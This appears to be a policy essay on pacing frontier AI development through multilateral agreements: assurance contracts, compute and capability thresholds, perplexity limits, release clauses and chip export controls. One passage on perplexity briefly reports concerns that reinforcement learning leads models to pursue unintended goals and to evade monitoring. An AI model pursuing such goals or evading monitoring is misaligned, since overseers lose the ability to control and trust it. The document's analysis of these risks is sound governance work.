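An assurance contract removes the gamble because each party signs a promise that takes effect only if enough others sign the same promise by a deadline. The crowdfunding site Kickstarter works this way, charging backers only if a project reaches its target. For the company in the example, signing is worth 20*p*, since it loses nothing if the others refuse. Each promise depends on the others' signatures instead of their conduct, so no company has to slow down first. All the signatories become bound at the same time, when the last necessary signature arrives.

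The economist Alex Tabarrok proposed a stronger version in 1998, in which an organiser pays the signatories if too few people sign. A foundation might offer to cover signatories' audit costs if the AI contract failed. Even a company that thought the contract was almost certain to fail would then have a reason to sign.

An assurance contract protects signatories only against acting alone. A company might still hope that others will reach the threshold without it, as some countries do with environmental treaties, or might sign and then cheat. Antitrust law could also prevent American companies from signing without government support. But a precise contract would at least show which offers were serious, because a company that refused to sign a text containing its own published condition would have to explain why.

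No text of a minimum-participation clause for AI developers is public. According to The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem*, Altman described to employees in October three proposals that the industry had discussed, and getting every frontier developer to agree on one looked difficult.

### Counting labs, compute or capability

The simplest threshold is a number of companies, but it is also the easiest to meet without the leading ones. If the contract needed eight signatures out of ten, the eight slowest companies could bring it into force while the two leaders stayed out and kept racing. The drafters could require certain companies to sign, but then each of those companies could block the contract by refusing.

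A threshold based on compute gives large developers more weight. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, so if the contract counted only these two countries, American companies would hold about 90% of the total. Signatories could then reach an 85% threshold without any Chinese lab, but reaching 95% would require companies with at least half of China's compute to join. A single Chinese lab probably would not have enough compute to block the agreement, but Beijing could block it by directing all of them to stay out.

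The 85% threshold gives American companies vetoes instead. If no Chinese lab signs, the signatories need over 94% of American compute, so any American company with more than 5% of the two-country total can block the agreement. If five American companies each had 18% of the total, any one of them could block an 85% threshold even if every Chinese lab signed. The threshold would have to fall to 72% before the other four could go ahead without the fifth company or any Chinese lab.

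Small differences in the shares can also change who is able to block the agreement. If the true ratio is seven to one, American companies hold 87.5% of the total, and if no Chinese lab joined, any American company with more than 2.5 points could block an 85% threshold. If China doubled its compute while America's stayed the same, the American share would fall to about 82%, and Beijing would have a veto at 85% too. The contract should therefore fix the shares on a stated date.

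The clause would also have to specify whose compute counts. When Amazon rents chips to another developer, the drafters could credit them to Amazon, which owns them, or to the developer that trains models on them. If they credit the owner, compute that a signatory rents from a cloud company that refuses to join would not count toward the threshold. Crediting the user fits the clause's purpose better, but requires cloud companies to disclose who uses their chips.

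Even a careful count of compute is a poor way to predict which developers might overtake the signatories. Z.ai has stayed within months of the frontier on a small fraction of Anthropic's compute. An agreement could cover 90% of the two countries' chips and still leave out every Chinese lab close behind the frontier.

A threshold based on capability deals with this directly. The contract could take effect once every developer within six months of the frontier had signed. Moonshot would probably fall within that range on public tests but perhaps not on private ones, where open models lag further behind. Whoever chose the tests could therefore decide whether Chinese labs had a veto. A lab that wanted to stay out could also withhold its best model until after developers had been assessed.

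The drafters could combine these measures with two thresholds. A mild limit, such as 80% of normal speed, might begin when companies with 72% of the two countries' compute had signed. A strict limit of half speed would begin only when every lab within six months of the frontier had joined. The signatories' lead over an outsider that kept working at the signatories' old pace would last two and a half times as long under the mild limit as under the strict one. Chinese labs could delay the strict limit by refusing to sign, but they could not block the mild one.

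Britain, the United States and France used a similar arrangement in 1936. They agreed to limit the guns on new battleships to 14 inches, provided that the other powers in an earlier naval treaty accepted this limit by April 1937. Japan, which had walked out of the talks, refused. The limit therefore rose to 16 inches, but it still bound the three signatories.

### Perplexity as a yardstick

Pachocki wanted the common limits to rest mainly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text it has not seen. A language model gives a probability to each possible next token, which is a word or a piece of one. If *p*₁ to *p*ₙ are the probabilities it gave to the *n* tokens that actually came next,

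perplexity = exp(−(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*)

A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. Better models have lower perplexity. Researchers often use the logarithm of perplexity, called pretraining loss. They measure it after pretraining and before reinforcement learning, the stage in which a model learns from rewards for solving problems and behaving well.

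Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that perplexity has remained a useful measure while many benchmarks became obsolete, and that improvements in it have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity. A limit on perplexity would also capture gains from more efficient training, which a limit on compute would miss.

Kaplan's main objection is that perplexity leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) ("Anthropic responds to the idea of an AI speed limit") gives his figures. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss but scored 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal measure of overall capability. GPT-4.5 had a lower loss than o3 but scored 137 to o3's 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.

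OpenAI's history supports him. Zvi Mowshowitz observes in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) that the company's pretraining scores hardly changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years later. A perplexity limit set slightly beyond GPT-4 in 2023 would therefore have allowed most of the progress that followed. It would restrict progress more now, because OpenAI's pretraining has been improving quickly since GPT-5.3.

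Kaplan's other two objections concern how companies would respond to a limit. They could easily adjust their training so that the loss looked worse while the model stayed as strong. They could also put more effort into reinforcement learning, which he thinks carries a greater risk that models will pursue goals nobody intended. Anthropic uses thousands of training environments for reinforcement learning and has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Besides loss, Kaplan would track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research.

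*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives an example of how a developer could game a perplexity limit. A company could train a model never to use the letter Z. The model might be extremely capable, but its perplexity would be infinite because it would assign zero probability to words with a Z that appear in real text. Auditors would notice this trick at once, but they would have to read training code and data to find subtler ones.

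Larsen and colleagues also worry that, under a perplexity limit, companies could keep finding better training methods and save them until the limit rose. This is especially a problem for an agreement that some developers haven't signed, because those developers could use leaked or stolen methods immediately while the signatories still could not. Larsen and colleagues would prefer to limit research on pretraining methods as well, but they still think a perplexity limit would be better than none, partly because the signatories could amend it once they saw how companies gamed it.

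Perplexity is less suitable for deciding who has to join. Developers divide text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their published scores are not comparable. Larsen and colleagues think a third party could fix this fairly easily by testing every model on the same documents. But the third party would need each developer's model from before reinforcement learning, and a company that hasn't signed has no reason to hand it over. The threshold should instead use the finished model's abilities, which an evaluator can test through public access or downloaded weights.

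### Which labs are on the list, and who measures them

With a fixed list, every signatory knows exactly whose consent is still missing, but the list goes out of date quickly. The researchers' pledge of May 2026 named seven companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek. By December that list lacked Moonshot and Amazon, the makers of the leading Chinese and American open-weight models. The test-ban treaty has the opposite problem, because no one can remove a state from its list of 44, even if that state refuses to ratify.

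A moving list instead uses a rule, such as being within six months of the frontier, and adds new developers as they qualify. In June, Willison (2026) quoted an extreme version from the AI researcher Jeremy Howard, in which the lab with the top-ranked model would have to stop using it for frontier research, while everyone else could use it. Howard does not want to slow AI down and offered the rule as a challenge to people who do. He thought it would stop the frontier from advancing, but a lab in second place could use the best model to build a better one. The restriction would then pass to that lab, and the frontier would keep advancing as labs took turns in the lead.

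If the agreement could start only once every company on a continually updated list had signed, a new company could qualify shortly before the last signature and become one more holdout. The drafters can avoid this by fixing the list of required signatories on one date and using the updated list only afterwards, to decide which outsiders the signatories should invite or worry about. Only a law can bind a newcomer that refuses to sign.

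Measuring the signatories is the easier part. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that the company report how much of its AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee its agents, and how it divides its compute. Embedded evaluators from several organisations would monitor these figures and could also confirm that a company was keeping to a limit on the pace of development.

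To assess developers outside the agreement, the signatories would need frequent tests like those AISI and CAISI already run. Some of the questions would have to stay secret, but Chinese labs are unlikely to let secret tests written by American and British officials determine whether they must join. Each side could write half the questions and publish them after use, so the other could check whether they were fair.

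Someone also has to decide disputed cases. If the signatories vote, each is judging its competitors and its own obligations. A panel that applies a formula agreed in advance leaves less room for bargaining, although the parties would still have to agree on its members.

### A way out if an outsider comes close

A release clause would free the signatories from their limits if an outsider came within a set distance of them. Suppose that they are *L* months ahead, move at speed *s* while the outsider moves at *r*, and can return to full speed when the lead falls to *D* months. The limits then last

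(*L* − *D*) / (*r* − *s*) months

If signatories with a six-month lead slow to half speed while an outsider keeps the old pace, a release distance of three months means the limits last six months. If both sides then run at the same speed, the signatories keep a three-month lead. But if the true lead is only three months at the start, the clause applies on the first day and the limits never take effect. The release distance therefore has to be smaller than the lowest credible estimate of the lead.

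The lag is usually measured by how long ago a leading developer reached the outsider's present score, but this measure would make the clause dangerously slow to respond. If the signatories in the example halve their speed, an outsider six months behind spends the next six months reaching levels that the signatories passed before the slowdown, each one six months after they did. The measured lag therefore stays at six months while the real distance shrinks to three months of progress at normal speed. The measured lag falls to three months only in the ninth month, when the real distance is just six weeks.

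The clause should instead measure distance in capability. On Anthropic's internal scale, leading models have recently gained about 14 points a year, so three months of normal progress is about 3.5 points. This conversion needs occasional updating because the pace of progress changes. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on Epoch's index grew almost twice as fast in the last two years as in the previous two.

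A release clause makes restraint much more attractive to companies that fear being overtaken. In the three-lab example with *v* at 40, restraint is worth 90 to A and B if C stays behind and 30 if C overtakes them, against 80 for racing. Let *q* be the chance that C would overtake them if the limits stayed, and *c* the chance that the clause frees them in time to race as well as before. Restraint then beats racing when

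*q* < 10 / (60 − 50*c*)

| Chance that the clause works in time (*c*) | Restraint pays if the chance of overtaking is below |
|---|---|
| 0 | 17% |
| 50% | 29% |
| 80% | 50% |
| 100% | 100% |

This is somewhat generous, because A and B would resume with a smaller lead. If racing were then worth only 70 to them, a clause that worked 80% of the time would raise the cut-off to 36% rather than 50%.

The drawback is that one outsider can end the agreement for everybody. With *q* near 50%, the signatories would lose their limits about half the time, either because the clause released them or because C overtook them. Even so, the overall risk of catastrophe in this example would be about 15.5%, lower than the 20% risk if A and B had raced from the start.

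C may not want to end the agreement, because the limits slow its rivals. A company that cares about profit might therefore stay just outside the release distance, or hide its best model until it is ready to overtake them. A government that wanted to disrupt the agreement might instead help its labs get within that distance.

Signatories can abuse the clause too. A signatory that regretted joining could sell chips to an outsider, or let the outsider copy its models, and then claim its release. A signatory that published its weights could trigger the release unintentionally. The contract could deny release to any signatory that had helped the outsider catch up, though copying by distillation is hard to trace.

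The clause does less damage if it loosens the limits instead of ending them. Suppose C comes within three months of the signatories while moving at 75% of their normal speed. The signatories can stop it from gaining by also moving at 75%, and keep the remaining quarter of their effort for safety work. They could slow down again if C fell back. Loosening the limits would also reduce the burst of progress that might follow if every signatory were suddenly free to use the methods it had saved up.

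The naval treaty of 1936 limited battleships to 35,000 tons but let members build larger ones if an outsider did. In 1938 Japan, an outsider, refused to say whether it was exceeding the limit, and the three members raised their own to 45,000 tons. Japan was secretly building battleships that displaced more than 60,000 tons. The members had kept a common limit, but because they had poor information, they had set it well below the size of Japan's ships.

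An ordinary right of withdrawal would be too slow for AI. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, which Anthropic mentions as a precedent, required six months' notice. A signatory working at half speed during those six months would lose three months to an outsider at full speed, which is the entire lead on the more pessimistic estimates.

### Renewing the agreement and admitting latecomers

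Short terms limit what the signatories can lose if they have misjudged the outsiders. A three-month agreement to work at half speed shortens their lead over an outsider working at their old pace by at most a month and a half. They could then measure the gap again before extending the agreement. Companies that disagree about whether the lead is three months or nine could still agree to a first term that was safe on either estimate.

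If every signatory also has to consent to each renewal, any of them can hold out for better terms every three months. The contract could instead continue automatically unless, say, a third of the signatories voted to end it. One company could still leave, but it could not cancel everyone else's limits by staying silent. With very short terms, companies that expect the limits to end soon will also spend the time preparing to race.

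The terms for joining later determine whether outsiders gain by waiting. If the agreement sets a ceiling on capability and admits latecomers on equal terms, a Chinese lab can catch up first and join when it has nothing left to give up. Harsh terms for latecomers would discourage this, but might also keep them out for good. A better rule would give favourable terms to anyone who joined by a published date and ordinary terms after that. The founders should not be able to reject an applicant that accepts the limits and inspections, or critics could fairly call the agreement a cartel.

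Under a speed limit, the favourable terms could include permission to catch up partway. Suppose the founders work at half speed and let a lab six months behind them work at 75%. After a year, the lab would be three months behind. If it stayed out, worked at full speed and copied nothing, it would catch up completely in that year. The concession lets the lab catch up by half as much as it could by refusing, so the founders would have to make up the rest another way.

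## Trade restrictions and payments to bring outsiders in

Permission to catch up partway may not be enough to make an outsider sign. The signatories can also make staying out less attractive, or pay outsiders to join. Premise 4 of the argument from outsiders is false if either method works without too great a sacrifice by the signatories, or if they can slow outsiders down without the outsiders' consent. Trade restrictions might do both, because a shortage of chips would give an outsider a reason to sign and slow it down if it refused.

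### The Montreal Protocol's ban and its fund

The Montreal Protocol penalised countries that stayed out and helped poorer ones that joined. Its trade rules, published by the UN Environment Programme as *Article 4*, required every member to ban imports of the main ozone-depleting chemicals from non-members, starting on 1 January 1990.

The protocol also discouraged exports to non-members. It measures a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports. From 1993, under the text in the Gesetzblatt der DDR (1989), East Germany's law gazette, a member could no longer subtract exports to non-members, so they counted against its own allowance. Members that ratified the original treaty but not its later amendments could also face trade restrictions. In a government memo, the Global Atmosphere Division warned that a country that did not ratify the 1990 London Amendment would face a trade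 ban on the chemicals the amendment had added.

Duncan Brack, who has studied the protocol's trade rules, notes that a country could escape the restrictions without joining if its data showed that it was keeping to the limits. The ban therefore depended on a country's conduct rather than on whether it had signed.

The members also agreed to list products that contained the chemicals, such as refrigerators, and to stop importing those products from non-members. They considered banning products made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with a controlled solvent. In 1993 they decided that this was not feasible, since inspectors can seldom tell from a finished circuit board what was used to clean it.

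Joining cost poorer countries little. Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the main chemicals per person could delay their cuts by ten years. In 1990 the members also created the Multilateral Fund, through which industrialised countries pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to substitutes. Its first three-year budget was 160 million dollars, with another 80 million if China and India joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992.

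China and India stayed out while they faced the trade ban without the fund and joined after the fund existed, which suggests that the fund helped bring them in. Both had large home markets and could make the chemicals themselves, so they had less to fear from the ban than South Korea, which depended more on exports. Barrett credits the trade restrictions mainly with deterring free riders, and the payments with making membership worthwhile for poor countries. But according to Brack, the negotiators disagreed about whether the trade rules mattered more for winning members or for stopping industry from moving to non-members. Companies were also finding substitutes at the time, which made joining cheaper for everyone.

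In a 1997 paper, Barrett explained how a trade ban can make an agreement stable even though it also hurts the countries that impose it. In the ten-party example without a ban, each of *k* members gets *k* − 3.5 and each outsider gets *k*, so the agreement stops growing at four members. If trade between any two parties is worth 0.5 to each, and members refuse to trade with outsiders, each outsider gets 0.5*k* and each member gets 1.5*k* − 8.5.

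| Parties already in | What the next one gets by joining | What it gets by staying out |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 7 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| 8 | 5 | 4 |
| 9 | 6.5 | 4.5 |

With fewer than seven members, nobody wants to join. Once eight are in, the last two gain by joining, and nobody gains by leaving afterwards. A minimum-participation clause set at eight would therefore let the agreement start beyond its tipping point. Enforcing the ban against a single remaining outsider would lower each of the nine members' payoffs by only 0.5, so the threat is believable.

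### Nordhaus's climate club

The economist William Nordhaus proposed a broader penalty in a 2015 paper on what he called climate clubs. Members of a club would agree on a minimum price for carbon emissions and charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He rejected a tariff based on the carbon emitted in making each product, because it would affect too little trade to persuade a government to join. Unlike most sanctions, which hurt the countries that impose them, a modest general tariff can also benefit a large importer by forcing foreign sellers to lower their prices.

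Nordhaus simulated a world of 15 regions with tariffs of up to 10%. With no tariff, no club that required serious cuts survived. At a carbon price of 25 dollars a tonne, a tariff of a few per cent was enough to bring in all or nearly all regions. At 100 dollars a tonne, even a 10% tariff could not bring in every region.

The penalty therefore has to grow with the sacrifice members make, which is a problem for AI agreements. A government that expects advanced AI to decide the balance of power is unlikely to give it up to avoid a 5% tariff, though it might accept a modest limit on the pace of development. Nordhaus's simulations also leave out retaliation. China responded to American trade measures in 2025 with export controls on rare earths, which are metals used in magnets and electronics.

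### Chips, rented compute, markets and models

Chips are the closest thing in AI to the chemicals in the Montreal Protocol, because a few suppliers control them and nobody can train a frontier model without them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) describes how concentrated the supply chain is. TSMC in Taiwan makes about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, the main processors in AI hardware. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the finest features on these chips, and two or three companies dominate the special memory that AI chips use. The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands and South Korea could together cut off most countries from advanced AI chips.

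Chinese executives say the existing chip controls hurt their companies. CSIS's *Countering China's Challenge to American AI Leadership* quotes DeepSeek's chief executive, Liang Wenfeng, as saying in July 2024 that money had never been the problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". In May 2025 a Tencent executive called the shortage of computing resources the most severe difficulty. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* says limited capital also holds back Chinese labs, particularly start-ups, so freer chip sales would not remove every constraint.

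Controls could extend a slowdown considerably. Suppose signatories are six months ahead and work at half speed, while an outsider copies half its progress. The signatories' lead would last 24 months on the simpler version of the earlier calculation. If controls left the outsider with half the compute it would otherwise have, the square-root rule would cut its own research to about 71% of its normal speed, and the lead would last about 58 months. The effect would take time, because controls restrict new purchases and leave the outsider with the chips it already owns.

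Limits on remote compute would stop a Chinese lab that cannot buy the best chips from renting them in a data centre abroad. The government of the country hosting the data centre could impose such limits, as could the cloud company's home government. They would also work against start-ups anywhere that own no data centres. Rented compute is also safer than chips as a reward for joining an agreement, because a cloud company can end a rental within minutes if a country later abandons the agreement, whereas the country would keep any chips it had bought.

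Restricting market access would put pressure on developers that earn money abroad but do little to those that sell mainly at home. The Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wrote the draft agreement with Scher, proposes that members ban imports of AI services from non-member countries. Otherwise, companies that skip safety work could undercut those that pay for it, and the companies losing business would lobby their governments to stay out of the agreement. A ban by the United States or the European Union would hurt Mistral or a Chinese lab with many foreign customers. Inspectors would have trouble enforcing a ban on finished software, however, because it rarely shows which model wrote it. The Montreal negotiators had the same difficulty with circuit boards.

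Access to frontier models is the one reward that developers control. In September 2025 Anthropic barred companies majority-owned by firms based in restricted regions such as China from using its models, wherever the companies operate. Anthropic's Tarun Chhabra (2025) told a US Senate committee that no other frontier company had gone this far. Developers could restore access to outsiders that signed, but this would make distillation easier. This reward therefore suits an agreement with a ceiling better than one meant to preserve the leaders' advantage.

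Withholding safety research is a poor way to get outsiders to join, because those who cannot read it will build more dangerous models, and any catastrophe would harm the signatories too. Signatories could instead publish methods that make models safer and give only those who join help with using them, such as engineers, test facilities and money for audits.

| Measure | Who could impose or offer it | Where it would have most effect | Main way around it |
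|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips and equipment | The United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Japan | Chinese labs, and countries without a chip industry | Smuggling, or chips made at home |
| Limits on remote compute | Governments that host data centres, and cloud companies | Start-ups, and Chinese labs renting abroad | Front companies |
| Market access rules | The United States, the European Union and other large importers | Developers with many foreign customers | Sales at home, and downloaded weights |
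| Model access and help with safety | Frontier developers and their governments | Companies without a frontier model of their own | Open-weight models |

None of these trade measures would bind Amazon or an American start-up inside the United States.

### Amodei's pacing behind tighter controls

Amodei's September plan uses trade measures mainly to hold China back. Stan reports that he wanted a ban on selling China advanced chips and chipmaking equipment, and US government action against chip smuggling and Chinese companies' remote use of foreign data centres. Global Times reports that he also wanted action against distillation. These measures are meant to widen the American lead that a slowdown would use up.

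If the controls work, the plan does not need China's consent, and democracies could begin pacing AI development even while talks with Beijing made no progress. But Amodei wants to keep the controls while the United States seeks China's cooperation, so Beijing cannot expect to end them by accepting a limit on the pace of development. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University told Global Times that Amodei wanted restrictions to protect Anthropic's competitive advantage. A promise to relax some of them in return for verified restraint would answer that charge well, but it would also give up part of the lead that Amodei wants to preserve.

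The US has loosened its controls on chip sales to China. In August 2025, the Trump administration let Nvidia and AMD resume selling some advanced chips there in exchange for 15% of the revenue, according to *A Strategy of Extraction* (Bauerle Danzman, 2026). In December, it also allowed sales of Nvidia's more capable H200. The government was giving up leverage for money, without asking for any restraint on AI.

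### Goldstein and Salib's threat to throttle trade

In *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (October 2026), Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib argue that China will not accept a pacing deal that leaves it permanently in second place. They conclude that the United States should be ready to threaten to throttle trade to win a deal that binds both countries.

An example with invented numbers shows what such a threat requires. Suppose that staying out is worth 60 to Beijing, and signing is worth 45 because China would remain behind. Throttling costs it 30 in either case. Let *c* be the chance that the United States throttles trade if China refuses, and *a* the chance that it does so even if China signs. Signing is better for Beijing when 45 − 30*a* is greater than 60 − 30*c*, which means that

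*c* − *a* > 0.5

Both the threat to restrict trade and the promise to lift the restrictions have to be believable. If Beijing expects Washington to restrict its trade whether or not China signs, *c* and *a* are equal and the threat has no effect, however painful the restrictions are. Better terms for signing reduce the pressure needed. If a right to catch up partway raised the value of signing to 54, a difference of 0.2 between *c* and *a* would be enough.

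Both chances are a problem at present. *c* is low because broad restrictions would be expensive for the United States. *How To Manage Tech Competition with China* (McFaul, 2026) puts the cost of a sharp break with the Chinese economy at over a trillion dollars in lost sales over a decade, and warns that separating the semiconductor industries alone would hurt American companies and allies such as Taiwan. Even in a smaller dispute, over Chinese cyberespionage, Washington was declining by the end of 2025 to respond with new export controls or sanctions because it feared upsetting a fragile truce, according to *U.S.-China Competition Accelerates Across the Tech Stack* (Just Security, 2026). *a* is high because many American politicians want to restrict China's access to chips for military reasons that a pacing deal would not remove.

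Pressure may also make Beijing less willing to sign. India objected to the test-ban treaty partly because the treaty could not take effect without India's consent, and a Chinese leader who gave in to an open threat would look weak at home. The same threat would do less damage if American officials delivered it privately and offered something in return. China can also make threats of its own. In the truce of October 2025, it paused its widest controls on rare earths, and the United States withdrew a rule that would have extended export controls to the subsidiaries of restricted companies. This suggests that each side will ease its restrictions if the other does the same, but also that neither can restrict the other without risking retaliation.

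The signatories could lower *a* by writing the reward into the agreement. For example, China could receive a fixed amount of rented compute each month, for uses the agreement allows, as long as inspectors confirmed that its labs were keeping to the limits. Neither side would have to trust the other for more than a month. The Montreal Protocol similarly lifted its trade ban for any country whose data showed compliance.

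### A treaty that denies chips to non-members

The 2025 draft agreement by Scher and colleagues would halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades. It would forbid anyone in a member country to train a model with more than 10²⁴ floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). Training DeepSeek-V3 took about three times that many. Members would have to use declared and monitored facilities to house every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025.

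The rules for countries outside are severe:

- Members refuse by default to sell them AI chips or the equipment for making such chips. Even other advanced chips need authorisation.
- Non-members may still rent chips in member countries, where inspectors check that nobody uses them for forbidden training. Members could ban this as well, along with access to AI models.
- If a country appears to be working towards superintelligence, members can move from sanctions and visa bans to sabotage by computer, seizure of chips and, as a last resort, military strikes.
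- A member that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice and, in that time, surrender or disable its large clusters and chipmaking equipment. It remains exposed to the same actions afterwards.

Members, by contrast, could buy chips under a presumption of approval. The MIRI Technical Governance Team also proposes that members share computing clusters for useful applications, and that richer members help poorer ones pay for monitoring. As in the Montreal Protocol, the agreement would penalize outsiders by restricting the same goods it offers members as a reward.

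These measures would probably work on most countries, since hardly any could build advanced chips if the United States and China both opposed it. But the draft makes those two founding members, each with a seat on the governing council and a veto over its decisions. This answers the complaint about second place better than Amodei's plan does, though Scher and colleagues accept that it would give up the American lead. The draft leaves open how to persuade China to become a founder. The researchers expect leaders to agree once they understand the danger, but admit that neither government was worried enough in 2025.

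The longer the restraint has to last, the more the rest of the world matters. Scher and colleagues estimate that an American pause would last around six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a joint American and Chinese halt would last perhaps a couple of years before the next country did. An agreement meant to gain a year or two could therefore manage with China and few other new members, but a halt of decades would need more.

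The threat of force is also hard to rely on. The MIRI team cites North Korea and Iran as examples of how governments can treat countries that pursue forbidden weapons, but Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building them. A government that feared an attack might hide its data centres or try to finish before anyone could act. To reduce the danger of mistakes, the draft requires evidence, a public explanation and an end to any action once the threat has gone. These safeguards would matter little if the target had nuclear weapons, as China does.

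### Weights that have already crossed the border

An import ban cannot recall a model that people have downloaded. Scher and colleagues accept that members could not stop people from using published weights, so they aim to prevent large improvements to those models. Their draft limits further training of existing models to 10²³ operations.

Their own figures show that a small group could break this limit without buying a suspicious number of chips. They calculate that 16 H100s, the largest cluster anyone could keep without monitoring, would need 7.3 days for 10²² operations, so the same cluster could reach 10²³ in about ten weeks. Chip controls would be much better at stopping such a group from training a new frontier model or serving millions of customers.

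Trade measures are therefore more effective against an open-weight developer's next model than against one it has already released. Even so, the developer's home government would find it easier than foreign governments to stop the next model, for example through China's proposed export licences.

### If China makes its own chips

Export controls give Chinese companies a reason to buy from Huawei, and every sale helps Huawei improve. By this argument, the controls cause a few years of delay and then leave the United States with no means of pressure. The National Interest's *Washington’s Willingness to Sell New Chips Shows China’s Growing Strength* (2025) says that China did not want the chips the Trump administration had decided to offer. If that is right, offering more chips would be a weak reward for signing.

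The usual reply is that China would try to become self-sufficient anyway. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* describes a Chinese plan to catch up in chip production in about ten years, and to stay close to American models in the meantime with smuggled chips and stolen technology. AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* says that SMIC, China's leading chipmaker, still gets lower yields and worse performance than TSMC, and expects copying the lithography machines to take many years. Chinese executives' complaints about shortages also cast doubt on the claim that foreign chips have lost their value. The Chinese government may refuse the chips even though the country's labs want them.

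How quickly China catches up matters more than whether it does. If foreign chips remain much better for five or ten years, that is long enough for an agreement meant to gain a year or two, but too short for the halt that Scher and colleagues want, unless China joins it willingly. Controls also lose their bargaining value over time, so a government that means to exchange them for restraint should do so before Chinese factories can replace the foreign supply.

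### Measures that companies cannot take alone

Anthropic, OpenAI and Nvidia can each refuse to sell to a customer, but they cannot impose a tariff, stop a competitor from selling, or make ASML withhold a machine. If several of them agreed to cut off an outsider, a court might also treat this as a boycott under antitrust law. Their agreement would therefore depend on more than one government to restrict trade, since a strict American rule would achieve less if chips could reach China through a third country.

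The American government has not decided what it wants from these powers. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published on 2 December 2026, describes a choice between bargaining with China over controls and enforcing them strictly, and predicts a policy somewhere in between. Strict enforcement would keep Chinese labs further behind during a slowdown but give China no reason to join the slowdown. Bargaining could bring China in, but only if the American government asked for limits on AI in return. So far it has asked for revenue and a trade truce.
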